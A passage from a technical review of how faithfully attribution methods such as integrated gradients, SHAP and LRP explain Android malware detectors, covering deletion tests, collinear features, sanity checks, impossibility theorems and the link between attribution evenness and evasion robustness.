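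The replacement value can also favour a particular attribution method. Suppose a linear detector gives INTERNET a weight of 1.5 and SEND_SMS a weight of 1, and an app has both. Setting INTERNET to 0 lowers the score most, so the deletion test rewards ranking INTERNET first, as integrated gradients does with an all-zero baseline. If removed features instead take their values from a typical benign app that has INTERNET but not SEND_SMS, removing INTERNET changes nothing. The test then rewards ranking SEND_SMS first, as integrated gradients does with the benign app as its baseline. Each baseline scores better when the test takes its replacement values from that baseline, so neither result shows that one baseline is more faithful.

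This does not explain why gradient-based methods outscored black-box ones in the benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues. The black-box methods LIME and SHAP also work by setting random features to 0, so they had the same advantage on Drebin+ and still did worse. The resemblance matters more for choosing among baselines, because a study that deletes features by zeroing them has little basis for recommending the all-zero baseline.

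Benign verdicts are particularly hard to test by deletion. The test only removes features that an app has, so it can't check whether the app was classified as benign because it lacks certain permissions. The benchmark's averages combine malicious and benign apps, so they don't show how well each method explains malicious verdicts. If the output is a probability, the curve can also stay flat while the underlying score falls substantially.

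Finally, a small drop has more than one possible cause. *HYDRA* (2026) presents an Android malware detector that represents apps as graphs and adapts to new malware. Its evaluation removed the part of the graph that an explanation had marked as important. The adapted detector's prediction fell by 0.221 on average over the malware families tested, while the prediction of an otherwise identical detector trained only on the original data fell by 0.064. For the FakeInstaller family, the drops were 0.442 and 0.205. *HYDRA* treats the smaller drops as a sign that the unadapted detector relies on spurious correlations.

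That is possible, but the explanation may also have marked the wrong part of the graph, or other parts may carry the same information, as the two permissions do in the example detector. The test measures the explanation and the detector together, so we can attribute a low value to the detector only if we already know that the explanation is faithful.

### Retraining and realistic replacements

Retraining the model is one way to address the off-distribution problem. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained without those features, test inputs that lack them are no longer off-distribution. Retraining takes a lot of computation, which is one reason why *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses another test.

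A more basic objection to ROAR applies to Android detectors. Suppose that all malware in the training data requests both SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE, and that a detector uses only SEND_SMS. If we remove this permission from the data and retrain, the new detector will use READ_PHONE_STATE and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate SEND_SMS as unimportant, even though the original detector relied on nothing else. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, but not whether the existing detector uses that feature.

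ROAD, the test that *H-Sets* adopts, keeps the model and makes the replacement more realistic. It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on the surrounding ones, plus some noise. It then averages the drop in the output over successive removals, so a larger value is better. A Drebin vector has no surrounding pixels. We could estimate a missing string from the rest of the app, but a good estimate would often undo the removal. For example, an app that calls sendTextMessage almost certainly has SEND_SMS, so a realistic replacement would restore the permission.

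*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes averaging the model's output over the values that a removed feature might take as more accurate than using a single replacement, but computationally intensive. For Android, removing related features together would be a compromise that takes less computation. Deleting the permission, the call and the telephony entry at once leaves a vector that a real app could have, and also accounts for features that substitute for one another. However, the test then can't show how the attribution should be divided within the group.

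Another precaution is to report more than one version of the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement on images because the choice can change the scores. It subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the curve for restoring features. It also mentions the alternative of finding the smallest change that alters the verdict. For the example app, this would be removing both permissions, a better answer than any test of single features can give.

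### Methods that disagree

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared five black-box methods on Android malware: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. The detectors, mainly random forests, used 295 features. For one app that a detector classified as malicious, READ_SMS scored +0.011 under LIME, which is evidence for malware, and -0.085 under SHAP, which is evidence against it. Across all five collections of apps, the average overlap between the methods' feature lists was below 0.3.

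Fan and colleagues also changed the values of the top-ranked features and checked whether the verdict changed. LIME did best and LEMNA worst, and the benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues also ranked LIME above LEMNA. But LIME was more repeatable in Fan and colleagues' study. Its lists overlapped by about 0.85 even between slightly different forests, while in the benchmark its lists for a single Drebin+ network overlapped by only 0.48 between runs. This is probably because random changes can cover 295 features much more easily than the hundreds of thousands in Drebin's scheme.

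Gradient-based methods agree with one another more often, but not always. In the PDF study, Bhusal and colleagues say that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientShap produced similar rankings, while the black-box methods differed greatly. In the lists they report, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the same ten features in the same order. GradientShap, which picks its baselines at random, shared only three of those features, while SHAP, a black-box method, shared six. Whether methods are gradient-based or black-box therefore predicts their agreement less well than they imply.

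The security expert interviewed for the study would use only methods that ranked the average position of images in the file first, which left integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. This rule selects methods by how plausible their explanations seem to the expert. If the detector had learned an artefact, the rule would reject the methods that revealed it.

Attribution methods also disagree outside Android malware detection. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet every requirement in a small, reasonable set. Different methods fail different requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

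Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement in published comparisons. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of Drebin+ on its predictions, as a model-stealing attacker might, and explained them with LRP. The copies' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 and with each other's by about 0.85. For Mimicus+, the overlap with the original was about 0.55. Models trained to give the same answers can therefore have top-ten lists that differ by several features, even with the same attribution method.

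### Criteria that disagree

The tests can't always settle which of two conflicting explanations is more faithful, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They construct a model with four binary features and explain its score of 20 for the input where all four are 1. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then evaluate three explanations, using each one's two top-ranked features to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

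| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The attributions in the first row exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, so their infidelity is 0. But the model's score depends on combinations of features. It is 1 with only features 1 and 2, and 7 with only features 2 and 3, so the second explanation does better on sufficiency. The third explanation gives the largest drop because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which lowers the score to 1.

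The example model is well behaved in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The criteria conflict because two of its permissions can replace each other, which is common in Android data. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the model's values to produce the conflict, so the example proves that the criteria can disagree without showing how often they do for real detectors.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is the correct one. Requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle what it means. A list of features may mean that the score depends on them, that they are enough to produce it, or that their attributions predict how it will change, and each meaning needs a different test. In their case study of US credit denials, the rules on what lenders must disclose help settle some of these choices.

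No such rules govern malware alarms, but the purpose of the explanation can guide the choice. Deletion suits a developer who wants to know which features an attacker could drop to evade the detector, provided the test includes combinations of features. An analyst who wants to know whether the five features displayed are enough to trigger the alarm needs the converse test. Infidelity is the relevant measure for anyone who reads an attribution of 0.5 as half a point of the detector's score. The risk is that researchers could choose a test after seeing which one favours their method. They can avoid this by stating the purpose and the test before they compute the results.

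*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a stricter standard. An attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. The set may include only changes the model was trained to handle. The paper's language model meets this second condition for missing words because its training data included a mask symbol.

An Android detector could be trained in the same way, by hiding random features during training. It would need a separate code for "hidden", since 0 already means the app lacks the feature. This would make the deletion test easier to interpret, but features could still replace one another. The detector would learn to infer SEND_SMS from sendTextMessage, so hiding the permission alone might have even less effect than before.

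If applied strictly, the standard would also disqualify the deletion results for Drebin+ and DAMD unless their training had included such altered apps. That seems too severe for Drebin+, because some removals, such as deleting one web address, give a vector that an ordinary app could easily have, and the detector's response to it is informative even without special training. Replacing hundreds of opcodes in DAMD's input with no-ops is much harder to defend. A reasonable compromise is to count a removal if a working app could have the resulting features, and to report how many tested inputs meet that condition.

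## Attributions that mislead without any attacker

Removing features from an app and rerunning the detector tests an explanation of that detector. It doesn't show whether an equally accurate detector trained on the same apps would yield the same explanation. With Android apps, the explanations may well differ because many features occur together.

### Permissions and the calls that need them

An app needs the SEND_SMS permission to call sendTextMessage. Suppose every app in the training data has both the permission and the call, or neither. Each training app then gets the same score from all four linear detectors in the table.

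| Weights of SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage | Score with both | Score with neither | Score with the permission only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and -2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For an app with both features, gradient times input and integrated gradients with an empty baseline both return the detector's weights. If the permission has weight 0 and the call has weight 1, an analyst would conclude that the permission is irrelevant. If the weights are 3 and -2, the call would look like evidence that the app is harmless. The data give no reason to prefer one of these detectors over another.

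Each explanation is still faithful. The last column shows that the detectors differ, and that an app with the permission but not the call would reveal the difference. The attributions mislead people who read them as facts about malware or expect them to stay the same after retraining.

When two features always have the same value in the training apps, their weights can depend on chance. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays as it was at the random start. The same is true of the weights from the two features to each neuron in a network's first layer. A penalty on squared weights, which support vector machines use, removes the difference because splitting a total weight of 1 equally gives a smaller penalty (0.5² + 0.5²) than putting it all on one feature (1² + 0²). This could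 explain why Briguglio and Saad's overlapping byte sequences had identical weights in a logistic regression but different relevances in a network.

Real features rarely occur in exactly the same apps. A few apps request SEND_SMS but never use it, and those few determine how training divides the weight between the overlapping features, so training on a different sample of apps can change the attributions.

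*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features (features that are close to linear functions of one another) can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. We can follow the core of the proof with the detectors above, whose weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. A faithful ranking puts the permission first for one detector and the call first for the other, but a stable ranking is the same for both. A ranking can therefore be faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of the two features open.

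The paper also calculates how unevenly different learning methods spread attribution across correlated features. The ratio between the features' attributions is infinite for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest. For boosted trees it is 1/(1 - ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, or about 5 when ρ is 0.9.

One remedy is to leave the order unspecified and report a single attribution for the group. All four detectors in the table give the permission and the call 1 point together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach. It proves that attributions to single features fail on some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for attributions to groups. But someone has to choose the groups, and in Drebin's features they overlap. The telephony hardware entry belongs with text messaging,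 but apps that only make phone calls also list it.

Researchers can also train several detectors from different random starts and average the attributions. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable but describes neither detector. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes malware, but not an analyst investigating an alarm from one detector.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* likewise warns that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions. Part of its proposed remedy is to hide random inputs during training. The detector would then have to work with either feature alone, which would rule out the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), but saturation would remain a problem.

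### SHAP and duplicated features

SHAP averages over combinations of features and needs a rule for handling the features missing from each one. Interventional SHAP fills them in from randomly chosen apps. Conditional SHAP averages the detector's score over apps that have the same values for the features in the combination. Sarpong and Commey note that the two forms agree only when the features are independent.

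Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examine both forms for Windows malware. Their main theorem concerns conditional SHAP. Suppose that m features always reveal one another's values and that the detector uses only one of them. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the change in the expected score. The first of the m features to appear reveals all the others, so it gets all the credit in that order. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each receives

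(score of the app - average score) / m

Suppose that 20% of apps have both the SEND_SMS permission and the call. The detector with weights 1 and 0 uses only the permission, so it gives such an app a score of 1, which is 0.8 above average.

| Method | SEND_SMS (used) | sendTextMessage (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.8 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 1 | 0 |

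Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a call that the detector does not use. A third duplicate would reduce the permission's share to 0.27 without changing the detector's scores.

An unused feature can receive credit even if it is not an exact duplicate of a used one. In a detector with two features, conditional SHAP gives the unused feature half the difference between the average score of apps that share its value and the average score of all apps. Suppose the detector scores an app 1 if it requests SEND_SMS, as 20% of apps do, and 0 otherwise. If 60% of the apps that request READ_PHONE_STATE also request SEND_SMS, then READ_PHONE_STATE gets (0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.2 in an app that requests it. If only 10% of those apps request SEND_SMS and the overall rate is still 20%, it gets -0.05, even though the detector is the same.

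Mohseni and colleagues regard these results as failures, and they are if we want to know what the detector uses. However, conditional SHAP gives the same attributions, 0.4 and 0.4, for all four detectors in the first table because it considers only combinations that occur in the data. Its attributions are therefore stable across equally good detectors, though not faithful to the particular detector being explained.

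Interventional SHAP gives the unused call no credit, but it runs the detector on mixtures of different apps. In the example, when a mixture keeps this app's permission and takes the call feature from another app, it has the permission without the call 80% of the time. No app in the data has that combination. Mohseni and colleagues prove that the mixtures differ in distribution from real files whenever the groups of features are dependent.

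Some attributions are still correct despite the proof, because the mixtures don't distort them in a linear detector. But suppose the detector also adds 4 points for any app that has the permission without the call. No training app would have triggered this rule, and it doesn't change the scores of real apps. Interventional SHAP would now give the permission 2.4 and the call -1.6.

Mohseni and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, on three collections of Windows programs. In two of the collections, byte frequencies, strings and byte entropy formed a correlated cluster. The team then added an exact copy of each of 20 features in one collection. In LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the 50% that the theorem predicts. As they added more copies, up to 100 per group of features, the loss mostly stayed between 40%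 and 50%. In XGBoost, the loss averaged 38% but varied widely. Some groups lost more than 80% of their attribution, and others briefly gained attribution.

The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the results by how the trees split on the copies. A detector trained without the copies could not split on them, so the team probably retrained. If so, the new detectors did use the copies, and the experiment demonstrates the ambiguity among equally good detectors, not the theorem about a single detector. The 49.5% is a total over 20 pairs. It would be near half if the two features in each pair shared the credit equally, but also if one feature took all the credit in each pair and that feature was the original in about half of them.

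Only some of this applies to gradient-based attribution. The theorems about conditional SHAP concern features that have no effect on the score. Such a feature has a gradient of zero everywhere, so the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all assign it zero, however many duplicates it has. But integrated gradients also runs the detector on off-distribution inputs, and retraining can change how any of these methods divides credit between duplicates that do affect the score.

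The theorems matter more for Android studies of concept drift, several of which use SHAP. With the conditional form, a feature's importance can change over the years simply because other features start to appear alongside it.

### Attributions that survive a scrambled network

An attribution can also depend too little on the detector. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and checks whether the attributions change. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels. An attribution that stays the same in these tests can't explain what the network has learned.

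On image classifiers, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. But when the comparison included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With a zero baseline, both methods multiply by the input, so parts of the image remain visible whatever the weights are.

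The effect is much stronger for Android features. Suppose an app contains 50 of Drebin's roughly 545,000 strings. Gradient times input gives every absent string zero in any network, so the absolute attributions from two unrelated networks would have a rank correlation of almost exactly 1. A randomisation test on such a detector is informative only if it compares just the features the app contains, or keeps the attributions' signs.

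Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks outlines in a picture without using any trained model. A person who judges heatmaps by eye could therefore accept one that has nothing to do with the network.

### Why some propagation rules lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also fail the test, and identified the cause. The z-plus rule passes relevance back through each layer using only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the one directly below it and 0.4 to the other. The table follows 1 point of relevance starting at either the left or the right neuron.

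| Layers passed | Start at the left neuron | Start at the right neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers the two results are almost the same, so the explanation hardly depends on which neuron mattered near the output. Negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 1.5 and -0.5, which also add up to 1, the difference between the two results would double at each layer.

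In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then affect only the overall size and sign of the attributions. Fully connected layers meet the conditions, and convolutional layers converge more slowly.

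The team measured the effect on 200 images per network by propagating two random vectors from a late layer back to an early one and comparing their directions there. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, for all the modified propagation rules they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT. The rules that reached 0.99 include the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, the setting that Samek and colleagues recommend. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the z-plus rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for the two animals.

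For a malware detector, the explanation of a malicious verdict would then be nearly the same as that of a benign one. The comparison by Warnecke and colleagues avoids this problem because it used the epsilon rule, which matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. Although their Drebin+ network has only two hidden layers, the z-plus rule would still be risky for it because those layers are fully connected.

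Some researchers use the basic rule for the last layers and the alpha-beta rule for the rest. Sixt and colleagues found that this makes the heatmaps respond to the last layers, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or darker. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's has a similar limitation. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

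*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the failures differently, arguing that these methods show the input information a network uses for its decision rather than a score for each input. Even if this is right, an analyst can't tell from such a heatmap which features counted towards a malware verdict.

### What the randomisation test can establish

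Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods, partly because noise scores well on it. A method that returned fresh random numbers for each network would get an excellent result, because its attributions would always change. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

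Another objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers of a detector filter out a certain web address, no change to the upper layers can make that address affect the output. A faithful attribution for the address is then zero before and after randomisation, but this lack of change counts as a failure in the test. Binder and colleagues also show that networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, can keep much of their original output after that layer is randomised.

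The randomisation test also conflicts with tests that alter the input. When Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked parts of images with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does worse than all three in the randomisation test.

These objections make the test unsuitable for rankings, but the z-plus rule is still flawed. A proof about matrices shows that it loses information, and intact lower layers can't justify giving the cat and the dog the same explanation. The test is most useful as a warning. If the verdicts change completely but the attributions of an app's features don't, there is a problem to investigate, though a method that passes may still be unfaithful.

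### Explaining one score when the verdict depends on two

Many detectors compute one score for malware and another for benign apps, then convert the two into probabilities. With a malware score M and a benign score B, the probability of malware is

p = e^M / (e^M + e^B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(M - B))

The softmax probability of malware depends only on the difference M - B between the malware score M and the benign score B. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add the same function of the input to both scores without changing the probabilities. But that function's gradient is added to the gradient of each score.

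Let M be the example detector's score and B be 0, then add 2 points to both for apps with the INTERNET permission. The table gives the integrated gradients, with an empty baseline, for an app with all four features.

| Score explained | SEND_SMS | READ_PHONE_STATE | LAUNCHER | INTERNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, before the addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0 |
| Malware, after the addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 2 |
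| Benign, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Malware minus benign, after the addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0 |

The probability of malware is 0.67 before and after the addition, but an explanation of the malware score alone would make INTERNET look like the main evidence. Explaining the difference between the malware score M and the benign score B avoids this for any function g added to both, because (M + g) - (B + g) = M - B.

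An added function can also hide a feature. If we add 0.3 points to both scores for apps with LAUNCHER, LAUNCHER's attribution in the malware score becomes 0, and the artefact appears only in the benign score. Training could produce such a network unintentionally, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, which this addition doesn't change.

For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the attributions of the difference between the malware and benign scores are the malware score's attributions minus the benign score's. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the step that discards negative values. Detectors with a single output, such as Drebin, don't need this subtraction. When a detector distinguishes many malware families, the analyst has to choose which classes to compare, such as FakeInstaller and benign apps.

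The added function can't change the logarithm of the probability either. With two classes, the gradient of this logarithm is the gradient of M - B multiplied by 1 - p, so it has the same mild saturation as the probability.

Explaining the difference between the scores doesn't protect against every irregularity in the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Such a wave can affect the difference between the scores in the same way. Integrated gradients is much less sensitive to this because the wave's positive and negative slopes largely cancel along the path.

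Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest why the gradients of single scores usually look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. They think each score also serves as a rough model of what typical members of its class look like. To test this, they trained image classifiers to model the classes better. Their gradients were then better at identifying unimportant pixels, even when a separate, ordinary network was used to judge which pixels mattered. However, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. If the same holds for apps, the gradient of the malware score partly shows what is typical of malware, including features such as INTERNET that are also typical of benign apps.

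They advise against explaining single scores with gradients and recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in deletion tests. For a two-class detector, the difference between the scores is a better choice because it doesn't saturate as probabilities do.

### What attributions can't guarantee

The problems so far come from particular features, rules or outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

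The theorem concerns an analyst who uses only the attribution to judge how the score behaves near the app's current value of a feature, such as whether the score rises or falls when the value increases slightly. If the analyst is guaranteed to recognise a rising score with probability at least s, whichever model produced it, then the guaranteed probability of recognising a falling score is at most 1 - s, which random guessing can also achieve.

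A detector with one numeric feature shows why. The feature is 1 in the app and 0 in the baseline, and it can exceed 1.

| Feature value | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of detector A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score of detector B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If straight lines connect these points, A's score rises around the app's value and B's score falls. But completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both, since both scores go from 0 to 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a suitable bend in the score curve, away from the app's value, can produce any attribution, regardless of the curve's shape near that value.

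The proof requires that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the part of that interval the question is about. The set of possible models must also contain functions with such bends, as it does for neural networks of moderate size.

Drebin's 0-or-1 features don't meet the first assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values, which would cover pixels and bytes.

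Even when features are 0 or 1, a developer can't always tell from the attributions whether dropping one permission would be enough to evade the detector. The linear detector 0.5\*x1 + 0.5\*x2 - 0.3\*x3 and the example detector both give the app (1,1,1) a score of 0.7 and integrated gradients of (0.5, 0.5, -0.3). Removing SEND_SMS lowers the linear detector's score to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5, but leaves the example detector's score at 0.7.

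Sarpong and Commey cite this proof as a limit on every attribution method, but it applies only to complete and linear methods and only to certain questions. It is also a worst-case result, so it rules out only a guarantee for every possible model. Attributions could still be informative about the models that training usually produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to infer whether changing one feature by up to 10% of its range would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These tests favour methods that examine small changes, whereas integrated gradients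 explains the difference from a distant baseline. The results are therefore evidence against using integrated gradients to predict the effect of small changes, but weaker evidence about using it to predict the effect of removing an Android feature altogether.

Attributions do predict the effect of a change in a linear detector. In other detectors, the plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, although these have little meaning for permissions. An analyst can also always change the input and run the model again. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten numeric features takes about 20,000 runs, for a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms.

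For 0-or-1 features, testing only small combinations takes far fewer runs than testing all of them. For an app with 50 features, removing each feature and each pair takes 50 + 1,225 = 1,275 runs, while testing every combination would take more than 10^15. Those 1,275 runs would show that the example detector needs only one of its two permissions. For larger groups, attributions can suggest which combinations to test first.

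## Attributions when apps or models are deliberately altered

Malware authors can change an app so that a detector no longer flags it. If attributions reflect what the detector relies on, they should help predict how easy this is. Melis and colleagues investigated this in a 2020 study of Android detectors. They expected a detector whose attributions are spread evenly over many features to be harder to evade than one that depends on a few.

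Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin's linear SVM, limits the size of every weight during training so that attackers have to change more features to evade it. Attackers want the malware to keep working, so they can change only a few features, and adding features is usually safer than removing them. Suppose an app scores 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If one harmless feature has a weight of -1, adding it is enough to evade the detector. If no weight is below -0.25, evasion takes at least three additions.

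### Two measures of evenness

Melis and colleagues measure evenness from the absolute sizes of an app's attributions. Let m be the number of attributions and F(k) the share of the total that the k largest hold. The two measures are

E1 = 2/(m - 1) · [m - Σ F(k)], for k = 1 to m

E2 = (sum of absolute attributions) / (m · largest absolute attribution)

If all attributions are the same size, both measures equal 1. If one feature accounts for all of the attribution, E1 is 0 and E2 is 1/m.

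For the example detector and the app (1,1,1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, -0.3). The shares F(k) are 0.38, 0.77 and 1, so E1 is 0.85. E2 is 1.3/(3 · 0.5) = 0.87. For the same detector and app, gradient times input gives (0, 0, -0.3), so E1 is 0 and E2 is 0.33. Changing only the attribution method can therefore move E1 across most of its range.

### Five detectors under attack

Melis and colleagues compared five detectors that use Drebin's features. Four are linear (Drebin's SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression), and the fifth is an SVM with a nonlinear RBF kernel. They used the Drebin collection and the Tesseract data, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They simulated an attacker who knows the detector and can only add features. Their robustness measure is averaged over different numbers of added features and is high if the detector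 still confidently flags the altered malware. Sec-SVM caught slightly less unaltered malware than the others, but evading it took more than 20 added features on average.

For one FakeInstaller sample, both the RBF SVM and Sec-SVM gave high attributions to SEND_SMS and to a call that reads the network operator. The ten largest attributions ranged from 3.5% to 10.4% of the total in the RBF SVM, but from 3.4% to 3.5% in Sec-SVM. E1 was 46% for the RBF SVM and 73% for Sec-SVM, and the RBF SVM was easier to evade.

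This robustness makes the explanation less useful to an analyst. The ten features printed for the RBF SVM hold 62% of the total attribution, while the ten for Sec-SVM hold 34%, and the order of Sec-SVM's features depends on tiny differences. Spreading attribution evenly is also the opposite of sparsity, which Warnecke and colleagues counted as a merit.

The pattern is also less clear between apps. Sec-SVM has a lower E1 for a sample of the Plankton family (63%) than for the FakeInstaller sample (73%), yet evading it takes more additions for Plankton (39 versus 31). One reason may be that both measures are relative to the number of features. Based on the printed percentages, the Plankton sample has about 204 attributions and the FakeInstaller sample about 43, so a less even distribution can still involve many more features.

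For each detector, Melis and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the evenness of an app's attributions and its robustness. The table gives the Pearson correlations for E1, using integrated gradients with an empty baseline. For the four linear detectors, gradient times input gives the same values.

| Detector | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
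| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 |

They conclude that evenness and robustness are strongly connected. That holds for the RBF SVM, but every linear detector has a weaker correlation on the newer data. For ridge regression, the correlation is only 0.18 with E1 and 0.10 with E2, so evenness accounts for about 3% and 1% of the variation in robustness. The text reports p-values below 0.01 for all Tesseract results with these two attribution methods, but the table lists most of the ridge regression p-values only as below 0.1.

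The study also concludes that the plain gradient is unreliable for this purpose. The evidence comes from the RBF SVM alone, because a linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so its evenness never varies. For the RBF SVM, the correlation between E1 and robustness was 0.04 on the Drebin data and -0.78 on the Tesseract data. The second correlation is strong, but nobody could use it to choose a detector without knowing beforehand which sign to expect.

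### Why the correlation says little about faithfulness

E1 and E2 do not depend on which feature has which attribution. If we swapped the attributions of SEND_SMS and an irrelevant feature in every app, the explanations would be wrong, but their evenness and its correlation with robustness would not change.

The simulated attacker also adds features that the app lacks, and such features get zero attribution from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with an empty baseline. Take two linear detectors that give the same weights to everything in an app. One has a harmless feature with a weight of -1 that the app lacks, and the other has several with weights of -0.25. The explanations of the unaltered app are identical, although one addition is enough to evade the first detector and the second takes three. (The paper is inconsistent about whether its attributions come from the original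 or the altered malware. If they come from the altered malware, the attacker's additions themselves affect the evenness.)

Evenness of attributions can still correlate with robustness, because apps start with different scores. In a linear detector, adding a given feature lowers the score by the same amount in every app that lacks it. Apps with high initial scores therefore stay detected after more additions. They may also have more even attributions, since a high score often comes from many suspicious features. If so, the initial score might predict robustness just as well, without any attribution. The study does not compare the two predictors.

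A more direct test of faithfulness would add particular features and compare the change in the score with the change the attributions predict. Of the three methods in the study, only the plain gradient assigns values to absent features. In a linear detector, it predicts the effect of each addition exactly, but E1 and E2 lose that information because they reduce the whole gradient to one number.

Evenness may still be useful for screening because it takes little compute. Gradient times input needs one backward pass per app, whereas fully simulating attacks on a nonlinear detector can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Melis and colleagues suggest also rewarding evenness during training, which is riskier because training might make the attributions more even without making the detector harder to evade. Sec-SVM avoids this problem by limiting the weights themselves, including those of features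 that an attacker might add.

### When the explanation no longer matches the verdict

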